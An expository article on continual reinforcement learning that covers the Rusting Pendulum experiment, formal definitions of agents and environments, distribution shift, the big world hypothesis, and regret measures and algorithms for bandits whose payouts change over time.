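# Continual learning in unpredictable environments: regret, adaptation and the agent with one lifetime

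## Agents, environments, distribution shift and regret

Continual learning, also called lifelong learning, is the area of machine learning concerned with systems that keep learning for as long as they operate. The more common practice is to train a model on a body of data, stop training, and then use the model. This works poorly when the world keeps changing or is too large for any training phase to cover. Much of the theory of continual learning comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward, a number that scores each outcome.

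Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, built a small example of a changing world called the Rusting Pendulum. A program has to swing a simulated hinged rod upright and keep it there by applying torque, a turning force. The reward is always negative and gets closer to zero the more upright and steady the rod is. Friction at the hinge grows over time, as if the joint were rusting. One program kept learning through a single run of 250,000 steps. Every 30,000 steps, the researchers saved a copy and ran it with learning switched off. On an ordinary pendulum that didn't rust, the later copies did as well as the original. On the rusting pendulum they got worse, because a copy made at low friction had never learned the larger torques that a stiff hinge requires. The program that kept learning stayed close to the best possible performance. The same trend appeared across 30 runs. This is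 a toy problem designed to make the point, and the researchers concede that tuning the size of the learning steps might narrow the gap.

### The agent and its environment

In the vocabulary of the field, the program is an agent and the pendulum is its environment. The agent sends an action, the environment returns an observation, and the sequence of all actions and observations so far is the history. Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, define both sides by what they do with a history:

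- The agent maps its history to a probability for each possible next action.
- The environment maps that history and the chosen action to a probability for each possible next observation.

These definitions assume very little about the world. In particular, they do not require that any situation ever comes back.

A history soon becomes too long to handle whole, so practical agents compress it into a state, the agent's own summary of its situation. In *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Elelimy, Szepesvari and colleagues (2025) use this state to split the agent into a policy and a learning rule. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. A learning rule chooses a policy based on the history so far. At each step the learning rule picks a policy, the policy draws an action for the current state, and the environment responds with an observation.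 The action and observation join the history, and the learning rule may pick a different policy next time. In the pendulum example, the state comes from the rod's position and speed, and the policy chooses among seven levels of torque. Switching off learning means using a learning rule that always returns the same policy.

The agent's goal is to collect reward over time, and usually it counts early rewards for more than late ones. The discount factor, written γ (gamma) and lying between 0 and 1, sets how much more. The discounted sum of rewards from time *t* onwards is

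$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

With γ = 0.9, the second reward counts for 90% of its value and the tenth for about 39%. A reward of 1 at every step, forever, has a discounted total of 10. A discount factor closer to 1 makes the agent give more weight to later rewards.

Most of reinforcement learning adds the strong assumption that the environment is a Markov decision process (MDP), in which the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, by fixed probabilities. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues (2020), notes that if an MDP has finitely many states and actions, at least one policy is as good as or better than every other. An agent that finds such a policy has nothing left to learn. Abel and colleagues give the example of Go, where an agent can stop learning once it has mastered the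 game.

### Stationary worlds, resets and ways back

An environment is stationary if its probabilities are fixed, and non-stationary if its responses to the same apparent situation change over time. The rusting pendulum is non-stationary for its agent because the same torque at the same position and speed moves the rod less late in the run than early in it.

Khetarpal and colleagues describe two ways of looking at non-stationarity. Either the rules of the environment change, or they stay fixed but appear to change because the agent fails to observe something they depend on. Rust fits either description. An agent that could observe the friction and the elapsed time would see one fixed law governing the whole run, but this agent observes only the rod's position and speed. The two cases are hard to tell apart for an agent much smaller than its world, and in both of them a policy that used to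 work may stop working.

Training usually takes place in episodes. After each one, a reset returns the environment to a starting state and the agent can try again. In a communicating environment, the agent can get from any state to any other through its own actions, so given enough time it can undo any mistake without a reset. Examples include a robot on a grid of open squares and a Go program that plays game after game, which can return to an earlier position by replaying the same moves. Elelimy and colleagues point out that continual learning is unnecessary in these cases. Outside the laboratory, an agent often can't return to an earlier state, and its full history never recurs because it only gets longer. The pendulum run, for example, had no resets, and the agent couldn't have cleaned the hinge with any torque it could apply.

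### Freezing a policy, or learning throughout life

Behdin and colleagues call the practice of training a policy and then freezing it "train-then-fix". Many of the best-known successes of reinforcement learning followed this pattern, including the backgammon program TD-Gammon, the Go program AlphaGo, and the controllers for stratospheric balloons and for the plasma in a fusion device. They argue that freezing worked in these cases because the environment was stationary or easy to simulate accurately, or because the deployment was too short or too local for the world to drift far from the training data. Freezing is also the right choice for one checkers engine, which has provably solved the game and could not improve its results by learning more.

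Elsewhere, a frozen policy is exposed to distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. Robots trained in simulation face this shift as soon as they are deployed, because the simulated friction and mass are slightly wrong, the rendered images differ from real camera images, and real sensors respond with delays. Wear in the robot's joints then causes further shift.

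Shift can also come from the scale of an event rather than its kind. On 20 December 2025, a power failure darkened traffic signals across San Francisco, where Waymo operates driverless taxis. The cars were already designed to treat dark signals as four-way stops, sometimes after requesting a confirmation check. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company had set up these checks early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. This time the fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in a day, the requests piled up, and the delayed responses added to the congestion. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) described taxis that froze and caused traffic jams. The fleet had handled dark signals before, but not thousands at once, and the company's remedy was a software update for every car.

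Most deployed systems today adapt only when people notice that performance has dropped, retrain or reprogram the system, and freeze it again. If the world keeps drifting, performance falls between interventions and jumps back up after each one. An agent that learns throughout its life makes these adjustments itself, as part of its learning rule. It has no separate training and testing phases, because at every point it has trained on all its past experience and will be tested on whatever comes next. Abel and colleagues reserve the term continual reinforcement learning for problems in which the best agents never stop learning.

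An agent that keeps learning in an environment nobody can restart is harder to evaluate than a frozen policy. Researchers can run a frozen policy many times from the same starting state and average the results, but they get only one run of the learning agent. A low total reward in that run might mean that the agent learned badly, or that little reward was available.

### The bandit problem and external regret

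The theory of repeated decisions can distinguish bad learning from an environment that offers little reward, and the simplest example is the bandit problem, named after "one-armed bandit", American slang for a slot machine. A player faces several machines with unknown payouts and plays one each round, seeing what that machine pays but never what the others would have paid. Each round, the player must therefore choose between the machine that has done best so far and another that might turn out better. Choosing which advertisement to show a website's next visitor has the same structure. The problem was first motivated, in 1933, by the choice between treatments for successive patients in a clinical trial.

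Regret compares the player's earnings with what some alternative would have earned. In external regret the alternative is a single action, repeated in every round. Blum and Mansour (2007), in *From External to Internal Regret*, define it as a comparison with the best of the available actions in hindsight. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, express it as a formula. If machine *a* would pay $r_t(a)$ in round *t*, and the player chooses machine $a_t$, then the regret after *n* rounds is

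$$R_n = \max_{a}\sum_{t=1}^{n} r_t(a) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{n} r_t(a_t)$$

The first term is the total from the best single machine and the second is what the player actually earned. Suppose there are two machines, each of which pays 1 or 0, and an agent that stays with machine A for seven rounds before it moves to B:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
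| A pays | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| B pays | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Agent plays | A | A | A | A | A | A | A | B | B | B | |
| Agent earns | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The agent earned 4. Machine B, played throughout, would have earned 7. The regret is 3, or 0.3 a round.

External regret is a modest standard in that it compares the agent only with a player who sticks to the best single action. Exactly one machine pays in each round, so a player who always knew which one would have earned 10, but that total doesn't enter the calculation. An agent that earned 8 by switching at the right moments would have a regret of −1.

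Ten rounds are too few to judge a learner, because every learner needs some rounds to find out which machine is better. A better test is how its regret grows over many rounds. If the agent's regret kept growing by 3 every ten rounds, it would reach 300 after a thousand rounds, and the average would stay at 0.3 per round. Such an agent is not learning, or not learning enough. Regret is sublinear when it grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so that the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. Many authors call this vanishing regret, although only the average vanishes and the total may keep rising.

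### Oblivious and adaptive adversaries

Sublinear regret is not hard to achieve if each machine pays at random with fixed odds. The more surprising results hold without that assumption. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi imagine a rigged casino whose owner sets every payout in every round as he pleases. Theorists call whatever sets the payouts the adversary, even when it is the weather or a market and has no intent to harm the player.

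Against such an owner, any player who follows a fixed, predictable rule can do very badly. With two machines, the owner can work out which one the player will choose, make it pay 0, and make the other pay 1. The player earns nothing, while at least one of the machines would have paid in half the rounds or more, so regret grows in proportion to the length of the game. To avoid this, the player has to choose at random. An algorithm called Exp3 keeps a probability for each machine and raises it for machines with a good record. Because it sees only the payout of the machine it plays, it counts a loss on a machine it plays a quarter of the time fourfold, which makes up on average for the rounds it missed.

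Exp3's regret guarantee depends on what the adversary can react to. An oblivious adversary fixes all rewards before the first round, so they may vary over time in any way, but the agent's choices don't affect them. For this case, Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi prove that the expected regret of Exp3, with *K* machines and *n* rounds known beforehand, is at most $\sqrt{2nK\ln K}$, provided rewards lie between 0 and 1. The proof does not assume that the future resembles the past. With two machines, the bound is about 53 after a thousand rounds and about 527 after a hundred thousand, so the guaranteed average regret falls from roughly 0.05 per round to 0.005.

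An adaptive adversary can base each reward on the agent's past actions. The pendulum's rust is oblivious, because it spreads at the same pace whatever the agent does. A recommendation system has an adaptive environment, because the items it suggests today change what its users will want tomorrow. The table above is harder to interpret when the environment is adaptive. The row for machine B lists what B would have paid in each round after the agent's actual choices. If the agent had played B from the start, an adaptive owner might have set different payouts, and the agent might not have been able to collect the total of 7. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, conclude that standard regret loses much of its meaning in this setting.

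An agent acting in the world faces this difficulty and another. A bandit player has the same machines available in every round, whereas an agent's action may permanently close off some situations and open others that nobody foresaw. The central question is therefore what can count as rational learning for an agent that lives once, in a world it cannot reset or predict. Regret is an attractive basis for an answer because it assumes so little about the world. Elelimy and colleagues propose keeping it in a reformulated version that judges an agent by the situations it actually reached.

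## Why some environments reward learning that never stops

Learning uses computing power and can make a good policy worse, so an agent needs a reason to keep learning. Abel and colleagues specify when it has one in their definition of continual reinforcement learning, which depends on the environment, the measure of performance, the set of agents under consideration, and a set of base behaviours that they call the basis.

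### Learning as a search that may end

The basis contains the behaviours an agent can settle on. For a neural network of a given size, each possible setting of the weights is one base behaviour, and the learning rule chooses the next setting as experience comes in. Abel and colleagues treat learning as a search through the basis and ask whether the search can end. It can if some history *h* might occur after which the agent acts like a single base behaviour *b* for good. In symbols, with λ for the agent, *B* for the basis and *h′* for anything that might follow *h*:

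$$\exists h\;\exists b\in B\;\forall h':\quad \lambda(hh') = b(hh')$$

If no such history exists, the agent is a continual learner relative to that basis. A problem belongs to continual reinforcement learning if all of its best agents are continual learners. The definition refers only to the best agents because an agent can be a continual learner and still perform badly, for example by alternating forever between two bad policies.

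To illustrate the definition, Abel and colleagues built a grid world that switches among ten MDPs. All ten have the same squares and moves, but the walls and rewards differ, and each MDP has its own best policy. At every step, the world switches to another MDP with probability 0.001. The agent sees which square it is on but not which MDP is active. It learns by Q-learning, which keeps an estimate of the long-run reward for each action on each square and corrects the estimate after every move. The step size determines how far an estimate moves towards the latest result. One agent kept a step size of 0.1 throughout, while the other gradually reduced it to zero. Both chose a random action 15% of the time. Averaged over 250 runs, the agent with the fixed step size earned more reward, which Abel and colleagues call unsurprising. The other agent had settled on one policy, and no single policy suits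 all ten MDPs.

Whether a problem counts as continual depends on the basis, however. Suppose the basis also included the procedure "run Q-learning with a step size of 0.1" as one base behaviour. The more successful agent would match that behaviour from its first step, so it would count as settled even though it acted exactly as before. Abel and colleagues prove that, outside a special case, every continual problem becomes an ordinary one under some other basis.

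Abel and colleagues offer two defences of defining continual learning relative to a chosen basis. They conjecture that any definition involving learning and convergence has to rest on some arbitrary reference point. They also point out that designers can't choose a basis freely, because memory and computing power limit which networks they can build and which learning rules they can run. The second defence is more convincing. It makes whether an environment calls for continual learning depend on the kind of agent someone could actually build for it. Once the architecture is fixed, the answer is a matter of fact, though it may be hard to discover. Abel and colleagues prove that no algorithm can decide, for every agent, environment and basis, whether the agent will ever settle.

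The learning rule matters as much as the basis. Behdin and colleagues take a network with 32 units and 64 adjustable numbers. If its step size shrinks to zero, the network settles on one setting of those numbers, but it goes on searching if a second algorithm keeps adjusting the step size so that it never reaches zero.

### Tracking and converging

The effect of the step size is easiest to see when an agent only has to estimate an average. After each observation $y_t$, the agent moves its estimate $m$ part of the way towards it:

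$$m_t = m_{t-1} + \alpha_t\,(y_t - m_{t-1})$$

A step size of $\alpha_t = 1/t$ gives the ordinary running average, which weights every observation equally. This estimate converges because each new observation moves it less than the one before. With a constant step size, old observations gradually lose weight and the estimate tracks recent ones.

Suppose the true mean is 0 for the first 1,000 observations and then jumps to 1. Leaving out random noise, the two estimates develop as follows:

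| Observations since the jump | 10 | 22 | 100 | 1,000 | 9,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running average | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Constant step size of 0.1 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The running average reaches 0.9 only when 90% of all its observations come from after the jump, which takes another 9,000 observations. With a constant step size of 0.1, each observation removes a tenth of the remaining error, so the estimate reaches 0.9 after 22.

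The tracking estimate adapts faster, but it never stops being noisy. If the observations vary independently around the mean, its variance settles at α/(2 − α) of the variance of one observation, or about 5% for α = 0.1. That is as noisy as an average of 19 observations, however many the agent has seen. The running average's variance had fallen to 0.1% by the time of the jump. Which estimate is better therefore depends on how often the mean moves. With an observation variance of 1, the running average has the larger total squared error for roughly the first 18,000 observations after the jump, and the smaller total if the mean stays put for longer than that.

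Kumar, Marklund and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, analysed a mean that drifts a little at every step. The slower the drift, the smaller the best step size, because a small step size averages over a longer stretch of the past. An agent usually doesn't know how fast its environment is drifting, so they also tried an algorithm that adjusts the step size as it learns. It found the best step size in simulation, but their version used some knowledge of the drift, which such an algorithm is supposed to do without.

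### Predictable and unpredictable change

Tracking is wasteful when a change is predictable. Kumar and colleagues imagine an agent that forecasts electricity prices in a world with two seasons. A large network that receives the season as an input can learn a forecasting rule for each season and then stop learning. The seasons continue to alternate, but the agent treats the season as part of its state.

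A general objection is that one can redescribe any change, like the pendulum's rust, as a fixed law with a hidden state. An agent that could infer the hidden state from its history would need only a fixed policy. In the grid world, for instance, an agent with enough memory could learn all ten MDPs and then use recent rewards to work out which one is active.

The redescription is correct, and it amounts to choosing a larger basis. It helps a real agent only if the agent can infer the hidden state from its observations and store what it needs to know about it. Another example from Kumar and colleagues shows how little the redescription may achieve. An agent repeatedly chooses which of two coins to toss, and at every step there is some chance that a new coin with an unknown bias replaces an old one. The law of replacement is fixed, but knowing it doesn't tell the agent the biases of the current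 coins, so the agent has to keep estimating them from recent tosses. Most people would call this learning, even though the estimate can be described as a state and the method of revising it as a fixed policy.

Many real changes are less predictable than the seasons but more predictable than coin flips. An agent that can predict when a topic will return, as questions about ice cream do in summer, can better decide what to keep in memory.

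### Four sources of change after deployment

Behdin and colleagues identify four sources of non-stationarity that a system meets once it is in use:

- The agent's own actions change the environment. Automated trading moves the market it trades in, and each ride that Lyft's matching system assigns moves a driver to another part of the city.
- The environment changes for reasons outside the agent's control. Hardware ages, markets shift and regulations change. Some of these changes follow daily or seasonal cycles and others are unpredictable.
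- The goals change. A company or regulator may revise what counts as a good result, so the same action in the same situation earns a different reward.
- Situations arise that training never covered. The most dangerous are "black swans", rare and very costly events that an agent may wrongly treat as impossible.

Real cases often combine several of these. A larger state helps most with cycles, because past data show what will return, and least with new goals and situations, which may be absent from past data.

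The Rusting Pendulum isolates a change outside the agent's control. Behdin and colleagues added damping to the simulated physics, which slows the rod in proportion to its speed. The damping strength grew roughly with the square of time, with a little random noise. The learning program used a constant step size of 0.1, so its old estimates faded as the hinge stiffened. The saved copies were frozen and couldn't adjust. On the ordinary pendulum, frozen copies did about as well as the learning program, so freezing alone can't explain their decline on the rusting one.

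A friction sensor probably would not have helped the early frozen copies. They had never learned the larger torques, and they would not have learned them from an exact friction reading. The experiment is weaker evidence about retraining, because the frozen copies were never retrained.

### The big world hypothesis

All these cases involve a changing world, but the big world hypothesis extends the argument to worlds that stay the same. In a talk summarised by the Alberta research institute Amii (2023), the researcher Khurram Javed presented the hypothesis that for many problems the world is orders of magnitude larger than the agent, which therefore cannot represent the best policy. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Javed and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, conclude that agents have to update their approximations continuously. The two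 have a stake in this conclusion because they founded a company to build such agents.

The step from a big world to endless learning needs more than a difference in size. The argument has four premises:

1. The agent has less memory and computing power than a full account of its world would require.
2. For the task in question, no policy the agent can represent is best in every situation it will meet.
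3. Similar situations tend to come close together in time, so recent experience is a guide to the near future.
4. The agent receives feedback and can use it quickly enough to benefit.

If all four conditions hold, the agent can do better by fitting its policy to present circumstances, and refitting it later, than by keeping the one fixed policy that is the best compromise across all circumstances. The world as a whole may be stationary, but the part the agent is dealing with keeps changing. An agent too small to represent the whole world cannot distinguish this from a world that is itself changing.

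Kumar and colleagues suppose that a smaller forecasting agent in the two-season world has a network that can't hold both pricing rules, so it has to relearn each season's rule when the season arrives. As a numerical illustration, let the price average 60 in summer and 100 in winter, and let the agent store a single number. Apart from daily noise, the best fixed forecast, 80, is wrong by 20 every day. A forecast that follows daily prices with a step size of 0.1 is wrong by 40 when the season changes, but its error falls below 4 within 22 days and stays small until the next change.

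*On the Role of Tracking in Stationary Environments* (Sutton, Koop and Silver, 2007) showed that tracking outperformed any algorithm that converges in a simple prediction task, even though the task never changed. Tracking had the same advantage in a program for playing Go. Letting an algorithm tune the step size had a large long-term effect in the tracking task, but only a small one in a similar task where converging was the right approach. *Investigating Experience* (Koop, 2008) traces the advantage to "temporal coherence", the tendency of experience to stay consistent over short periods. Because of this consistency, the agent's current experience predicts what it will meet next, so a memory that favours the recent past can outperform the best static solution.

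Go also appears in the literature as an example of the opposite, a game an agent can master and then stop learning. Both descriptions can be right, depending on the agent. A perfect policy for Go exists, and an agent able to represent it would have no reason to keep learning. The programs of 2007 were far from able to represent it, so they gained by adapting. Checkers is a clearer exception. One engine has already solved it, so the second premise fails there, however small the engine is compared with the world. More generally, a larger agent has less need to track. AlphaGo, for example, beat the world champion with a frozen policy.

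Limited capacity can also keep average regret from vanishing, even when the environment's rules never change. Kumar and colleagues show this with an agent that has to predict the next digit in a sequence of zeros and ones. The probability that the digit flips from one step to the next is fixed but unknown. With enough memory, an agent can estimate this probability, and its average regret against a predictor that already knows it vanishes. With one bit of memory, an agent can't hold both the latest digit and an estimate. Their one-bit agent keeps the latest digit and relies on its designer's prior guess about how often the digit flips. If the designer expected flips 60% of the time but the digit actually flips 20% of the time, the agent predicts a flip at every step and is right 20% of the time, while the informed predictor is right 80% of the time. The agent's average regret stays at 0.6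 per step, however long it runs.

This regret persists partly because of what the agent is compared with. No agent with one bit of memory could match a predictor that knows both the latest digit and the flip probability, so the shortfall is a poor measure of how well this agent used its bit. Kumar and colleagues observe that continual learning often has no obvious benchmark, fixed or changing, and that a sensible one must account for the agent's computing limits.

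### Whether a bigger agent escapes the argument

Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) argue in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* that building a bigger agent doesn't remove the limit, because every agent is part of the world it acts in. They model the world as an unbounded computer that runs the agent in a finite part of its memory. One such world is Conway's Game of Life, an endless grid of black and white cells that follow simple local rules and can carry out any computation. An agent inside it has finitely many internal states, so there are some sequences of inputs and outputs it can never reproduce.

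This supports the first premise for agents of every size, but it doesn't establish the second. The checkers engine also runs inside the physical world, and its task still fits into its memory. Lewandowski and colleagues avoid the gap by defining a goal that always exceeds the agent's capacity. They call it interactivity:

$$I = K(\text{future}) - K(\text{future}\mid\text{past})$$

Here *K* is the length of the shortest program that produces a given sequence, and the sequences record the agent's inputs and outputs. In the second term, the program may use the past as data. Interactivity is high when the agent's future behaviour is complex on its own but predictable from its past. Since no algorithm can compute *K* in general, the researchers approximate interactivity by comparing the prediction errors of a frozen predictor with those of one that keeps learning.

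Lewandowski and colleagues prove that an agent pursuing this approximate goal is limited by its capacity, and that if it stops learning, it does worse than it could. This result depends heavily on the choice of goal, because a predictor that stops changing makes the same errors as its frozen copy and so scores zero by definition. The theorem therefore shows that at least one goal requires endless learning, but leaves open whether ordinary goals, such as forecasting prices, do too. The researchers also propose that interactivity measures an agent's ability to keep adapting, but describe this thesis as speculative.

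Their experiment also shows that an agent may fail to keep learning even when its goal requires it. Each agent observed only its own actions and had to keep producing behaviour that its predictor could not yet predict but could learn to. Deep linear networks did this, and deeper ones scored higher. Networks with a standard non-linear component collapsed, apparently through loss of plasticity.

### Periodic retraining, general policies and missing feedback

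For many purposes, the periodic retraining that companies already do may be enough. Behdin and colleagues accept that this is a legitimate learning rule and that it can count as continual learning if the agent decides when to retrain. They object that people usually make this decision, which limits the agent to the remedies those people think of.

Kumar and colleagues describe a price forecaster whose owner trains a new network from scratch each month on the previous twelve months of data. This discards the computation used to train earlier networks, and the forecaster can never acquire a skill that takes more than a year of data to learn. With unlimited computing power and memory, the agent could retrain on its entire history after every observation, and would neither forget anything nor lose its ability to learn. The choice between retraining and continual learning is therefore largely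 about how best to use limited computing power and memory. Where the world changes little between retrainings, an agent gains little by learning continually.

Another option is to train a policy on such a wide range of conditions that it can cope with change while frozen. Behdin and colleagues think this gives the agent an early advantage that eventually runs out, because training covers only a finite range. Language models are a harder case because they can adapt to the text in front of them while their weights stay fixed. That text can be regarded as memory, and the adaptation as a learning rule. Behdin and colleagues leave open whether a limited amount of text can support exploration or tracing a reward back to the action that earned it. Under Abel and colleagues' definition, whether such a model is still learning depends on whether the basis consists of fixed responses or of whole procedures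 for responding to a text.

An agent needs feedback to learn. Behdin and colleagues limit their thesis to what they call measurable deployment, in which an agent with limited capacity keeps receiving a reliable reward signal. A robot vacuum cleaner in a well-instrumented factory might qualify, but one in a home gets sporadic feedback at best. A failing sensor is worse than none, because the agent can learn the wrong behavior from it.

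Safety is also an argument for freezing, because engineers can test a fixed policy thoroughly before release, whereas a learning agent may later behave in ways that nobody tested. Behdin and colleagues reply that a fixed policy also becomes unsafe as the world moves away from the test conditions. That is a fair point against freezing, but it doesn't show that a learning agent is safer. Their own advice to practitioners includes monitoring a learning agent continuously and keeping a fallback policy ready in case it behaves unexpectedly.

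## Regret when the best action changes over time

A performance measure for an agent that must keep adapting should show whether the agent adapted. External regret does this poorly because it compares the agent with a single fixed action. Suppose machine A gives a reward of 1 in each of the first 500 rounds and nothing afterwards, while machine B gives nothing in the first 500 rounds and 1 in each of the last 500. Playing either machine throughout earns 500, so an agent that earns 500 has zero external regret, even though switching from A to B after round 500 would have earned 1,000. The agent could earn 500 without learning anything, either by always playing A or, on average, by tossing a coin each round to choose a machine.

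### Switching, dynamic and interval regret

Dynamic regret lets the comparator change. Let $r_t(a)$ be the payout of action *a* in round *t*, $a_t$ the agent's choice, and $u_1,\dots,u_T$ any sequence of actions over *T* rounds. The dynamic regret against that sequence is

$$D_T(u_1,\dots,u_T)=\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(u_t)-\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(a_t)$$

Dynamic regret measures how much the agent lost relative to a particular sequence of actions, which can change from round to round. Many authors use the most demanding sequence, the best action in every round. When payouts are random, they usually compare expected payouts, so the best action is the one with the highest expected payout in that round, even if another happens to pay more.

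Switching regret limits how often the comparator may change its action:

$$S_T(k)=\max_{u\text{ with at most }k\text{ switches}} D_T(u_1,\dots,u_T)$$

Switching regret measures how much worse the agent did than the best sequence of actions, chosen in hindsight, that switches at most *k* times. When *k* = 0, it equals external regret.

Interval regret, also known as adaptive regret, keeps the comparator fixed but applies the test to every stretch of time from a round *s* to a round *e*:

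$$I(s,e)=\max_{a}\sum_{t=s}^{e} r_t(a)-\sum_{t=s}^{e} r_t(a_t)$$

It shows whether the agent did badly in some period, even if good results elsewhere hide this in the total. In the opening example, the standards rate three agents as follows (averages for the coin tosser):

| Agent | Earned | External regret | Switching regret, one switch | Interval regret, rounds 501–1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
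| Always plays A | 500 | 0 | 500 | 500 |
| Tosses a coin each round | 500 | 0 | 500 | 250 |
| Moves to B 20 rounds late | 980 | −480 | 20 | 20 |

With a fixed list of actions, good interval regret guarantees good switching regret. Nine switches divide a million rounds into ten intervals, and if the regret in each is at most the square root of its length, the total is at most about 3,200. Wang, Zhao and Zhou (2026), in *On the Relation Between Interval Regret and Dynamic Regret*, proved that the same does not hold for dynamic regret in general, though researchers had widely expected it to. In their counterexample, a learner chooses points in a round region while the best point moves steadily. With short intervals, the regret from relearning in each one adds up, and over long intervals a fixed comparator falls behind the moving one. If the best point travels a total distance of 1 in a million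 rounds, a learner with optimal interval regret can still have dynamic regret of order 4,000, where order 1,000 is achievable. They also give a procedure that turns an algorithm with good interval regret into a different one with optimal dynamic regret.

### Why unlimited change defeats every learner

No algorithm can keep dynamic regret low in every environment. Suppose that before each round a fair coin decides which of two machines pays 1, and the other pays 0. The agent chooses without seeing the coin, and past tosses carry no information about the next one. Under any rule, the agent picks the paying machine half the time on average, so its expected earnings over *T* rounds are *T*/2. A comparator that always plays the paying machine earns *T*. Expected dynamic regret therefore grows by half a unit per round, even if the agent sees both payouts after each round.

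Every learner's dynamic regret averages half a unit a round over all sequences of tosses, so it must be at least that high on some particular sequence. After a million rounds, the better of the two machines has on average paid only about 400 units more than half a million, so the agent's external regret is about 400, while its dynamic regret is about 500,000. A useful guarantee for dynamic regret has to assume a limit on how much the world changes, and the main algorithms differ in which limit they assume and whether they have to know it.

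### Fixed share

Fixed share, an algorithm by Mark Herbster and Manfred Warmuth, assumes that the best action switches only occasionally and that the agent sees every action's payout after each round. It keeps a weight for each action, with the weights adding up to 1, and repeats four steps:

1. Draw an action with probability equal to its weight.
2. Observe the payouts of all actions.
3. Multiply each weight by $e^{\eta r_t(a)}$, where η (eta) sets the speed of learning, and rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
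4. Take a small fraction α of each action's weight and divide it equally among the other actions.

The fourth step lets the agent adapt quickly after the change. In the opening example with η = 0.5, an agent that omits this step reduces B's weight to about $e^{-250}$ by round 500. B's weight then takes another 500 rounds to catch up with A's, and the agent earns about 500 in total. With the step included and α = 0.01, B's weight never falls below about 0.025. It overtakes A's seven rounds after the change, and the agent earns about 967 on average.

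Most of the missing 33 comes from playing the wrong machine about 2.5% of the time while nothing is changing. A smaller α would reduce this waste but slow the reaction to a switch, so the best α depends on how often switches occur.

A bandit player sees only the payout of the machine it plays, which makes it harder to notice when the best machine changes. Even so, the method in *A New Look at Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Stochastic Bandits* (Abbasi-Yadkori, György and Lazić, 2022) achieves dynamic regret of order $\sqrt{KT(S+1)}$, up to logarithmic factors, where *K* is the number of machines, *T* is the number of rounds and *S* is the number of times the best machine changes. The method doesn't need to know *S*. For two machines, nine changes and a million rounds, the formula gives about 4,500. Payout changes that leave the same machine best don't increase this bound, however large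 they are.

### Restarts, sliding windows and a budget for change

Counting switches is awkward when payouts drift a little all the time. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, limit the total movement instead. If $\mu_t(a)$ is the expected payout of machine *a* in round *t*, they require that

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\max_a\left|\mu_{t+1}(a)-\mu_t(a)\right|\le V$$

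*V* is the variation budget. The swap in the opening example uses a budget of 1, and would use the same amount if it were spread over a thousand rounds in steps of 0.001.

Their algorithm, Rexp3, divides time into batches of equal length. At the start of each batch it sets all weights back to 1, and then it runs the bandit algorithm Exp3 until the batch ends. The right batch length balances two costs. Within a batch of length *b*, Exp3 has regret of order $\sqrt{b}$ against the best single machine, which adds up to $T/\sqrt{b}$ over all *T*/*b* batches. The second cost arises because the best machine may change during a batch. If expected payouts move by *v* within a batch, its best single machine falls short of each round's best by at most 2*v* a round, which adds up to at most 2*Vb* over the whole run. The two costs are of the same order when *b* is about $(T/V)^{2/3}$, and the total regret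 is then of order

$$V^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}$$

For a million rounds this gives the following orders of magnitude, leaving out constants and the effect of the number of machines:

| Variation budget | Batch length | Dynamic regret | Regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 2,150 | 21,500 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 460 | 46,000 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 | 0.10 |
| 10,000 | 22 | 215,000 | 0.22 |

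In a stationary bandit, the corresponding regret is about 1,000, so even a budget of 1 makes regret about ten times as large at this horizon. If the budget grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so does the regret, as in the coin-toss world.

Besbes and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can improve on this order. With a budget of 1, a million rounds can be split into 100 batches of 10,000. In each batch, one machine, chosen at random, pays with probability 0.51 and the other with probability 0.50. A hundred changes of 0.01 stay within the budget. But 10,000 rounds are barely enough to tell the two machines apart, and by the time an agent has some evidence, the next batch begins with a new random choice and the evidence is worthless. The agent therefore loses on the order of 0.01 a round, or 10,000 in total.

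In their simulations with a fixed budget, regret grew roughly as $T^{0.70}$, close to the predicted $T^{2/3}$. When the budget grew with the square root of the horizon, regret grew as $T^{0.92}$ rather than the predicted $T^{0.83}$, so the formula is a rough guide at horizons of up to 40,000 rounds.

Forgetting can also be gradual. A sliding window uses only the most recent rounds, and discounting gives older observations less weight, as a constant step size does. *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits* (Wei and Srivastava, 2021) combines each method with a standard algorithm that plays the machine with the highest plausible payout. It proves that periodic resets, sliding windows and discounting all achieve the best possible order of regret under a variation budget. The choice among them therefore depends on convenience and on constants that these bounds leave out.

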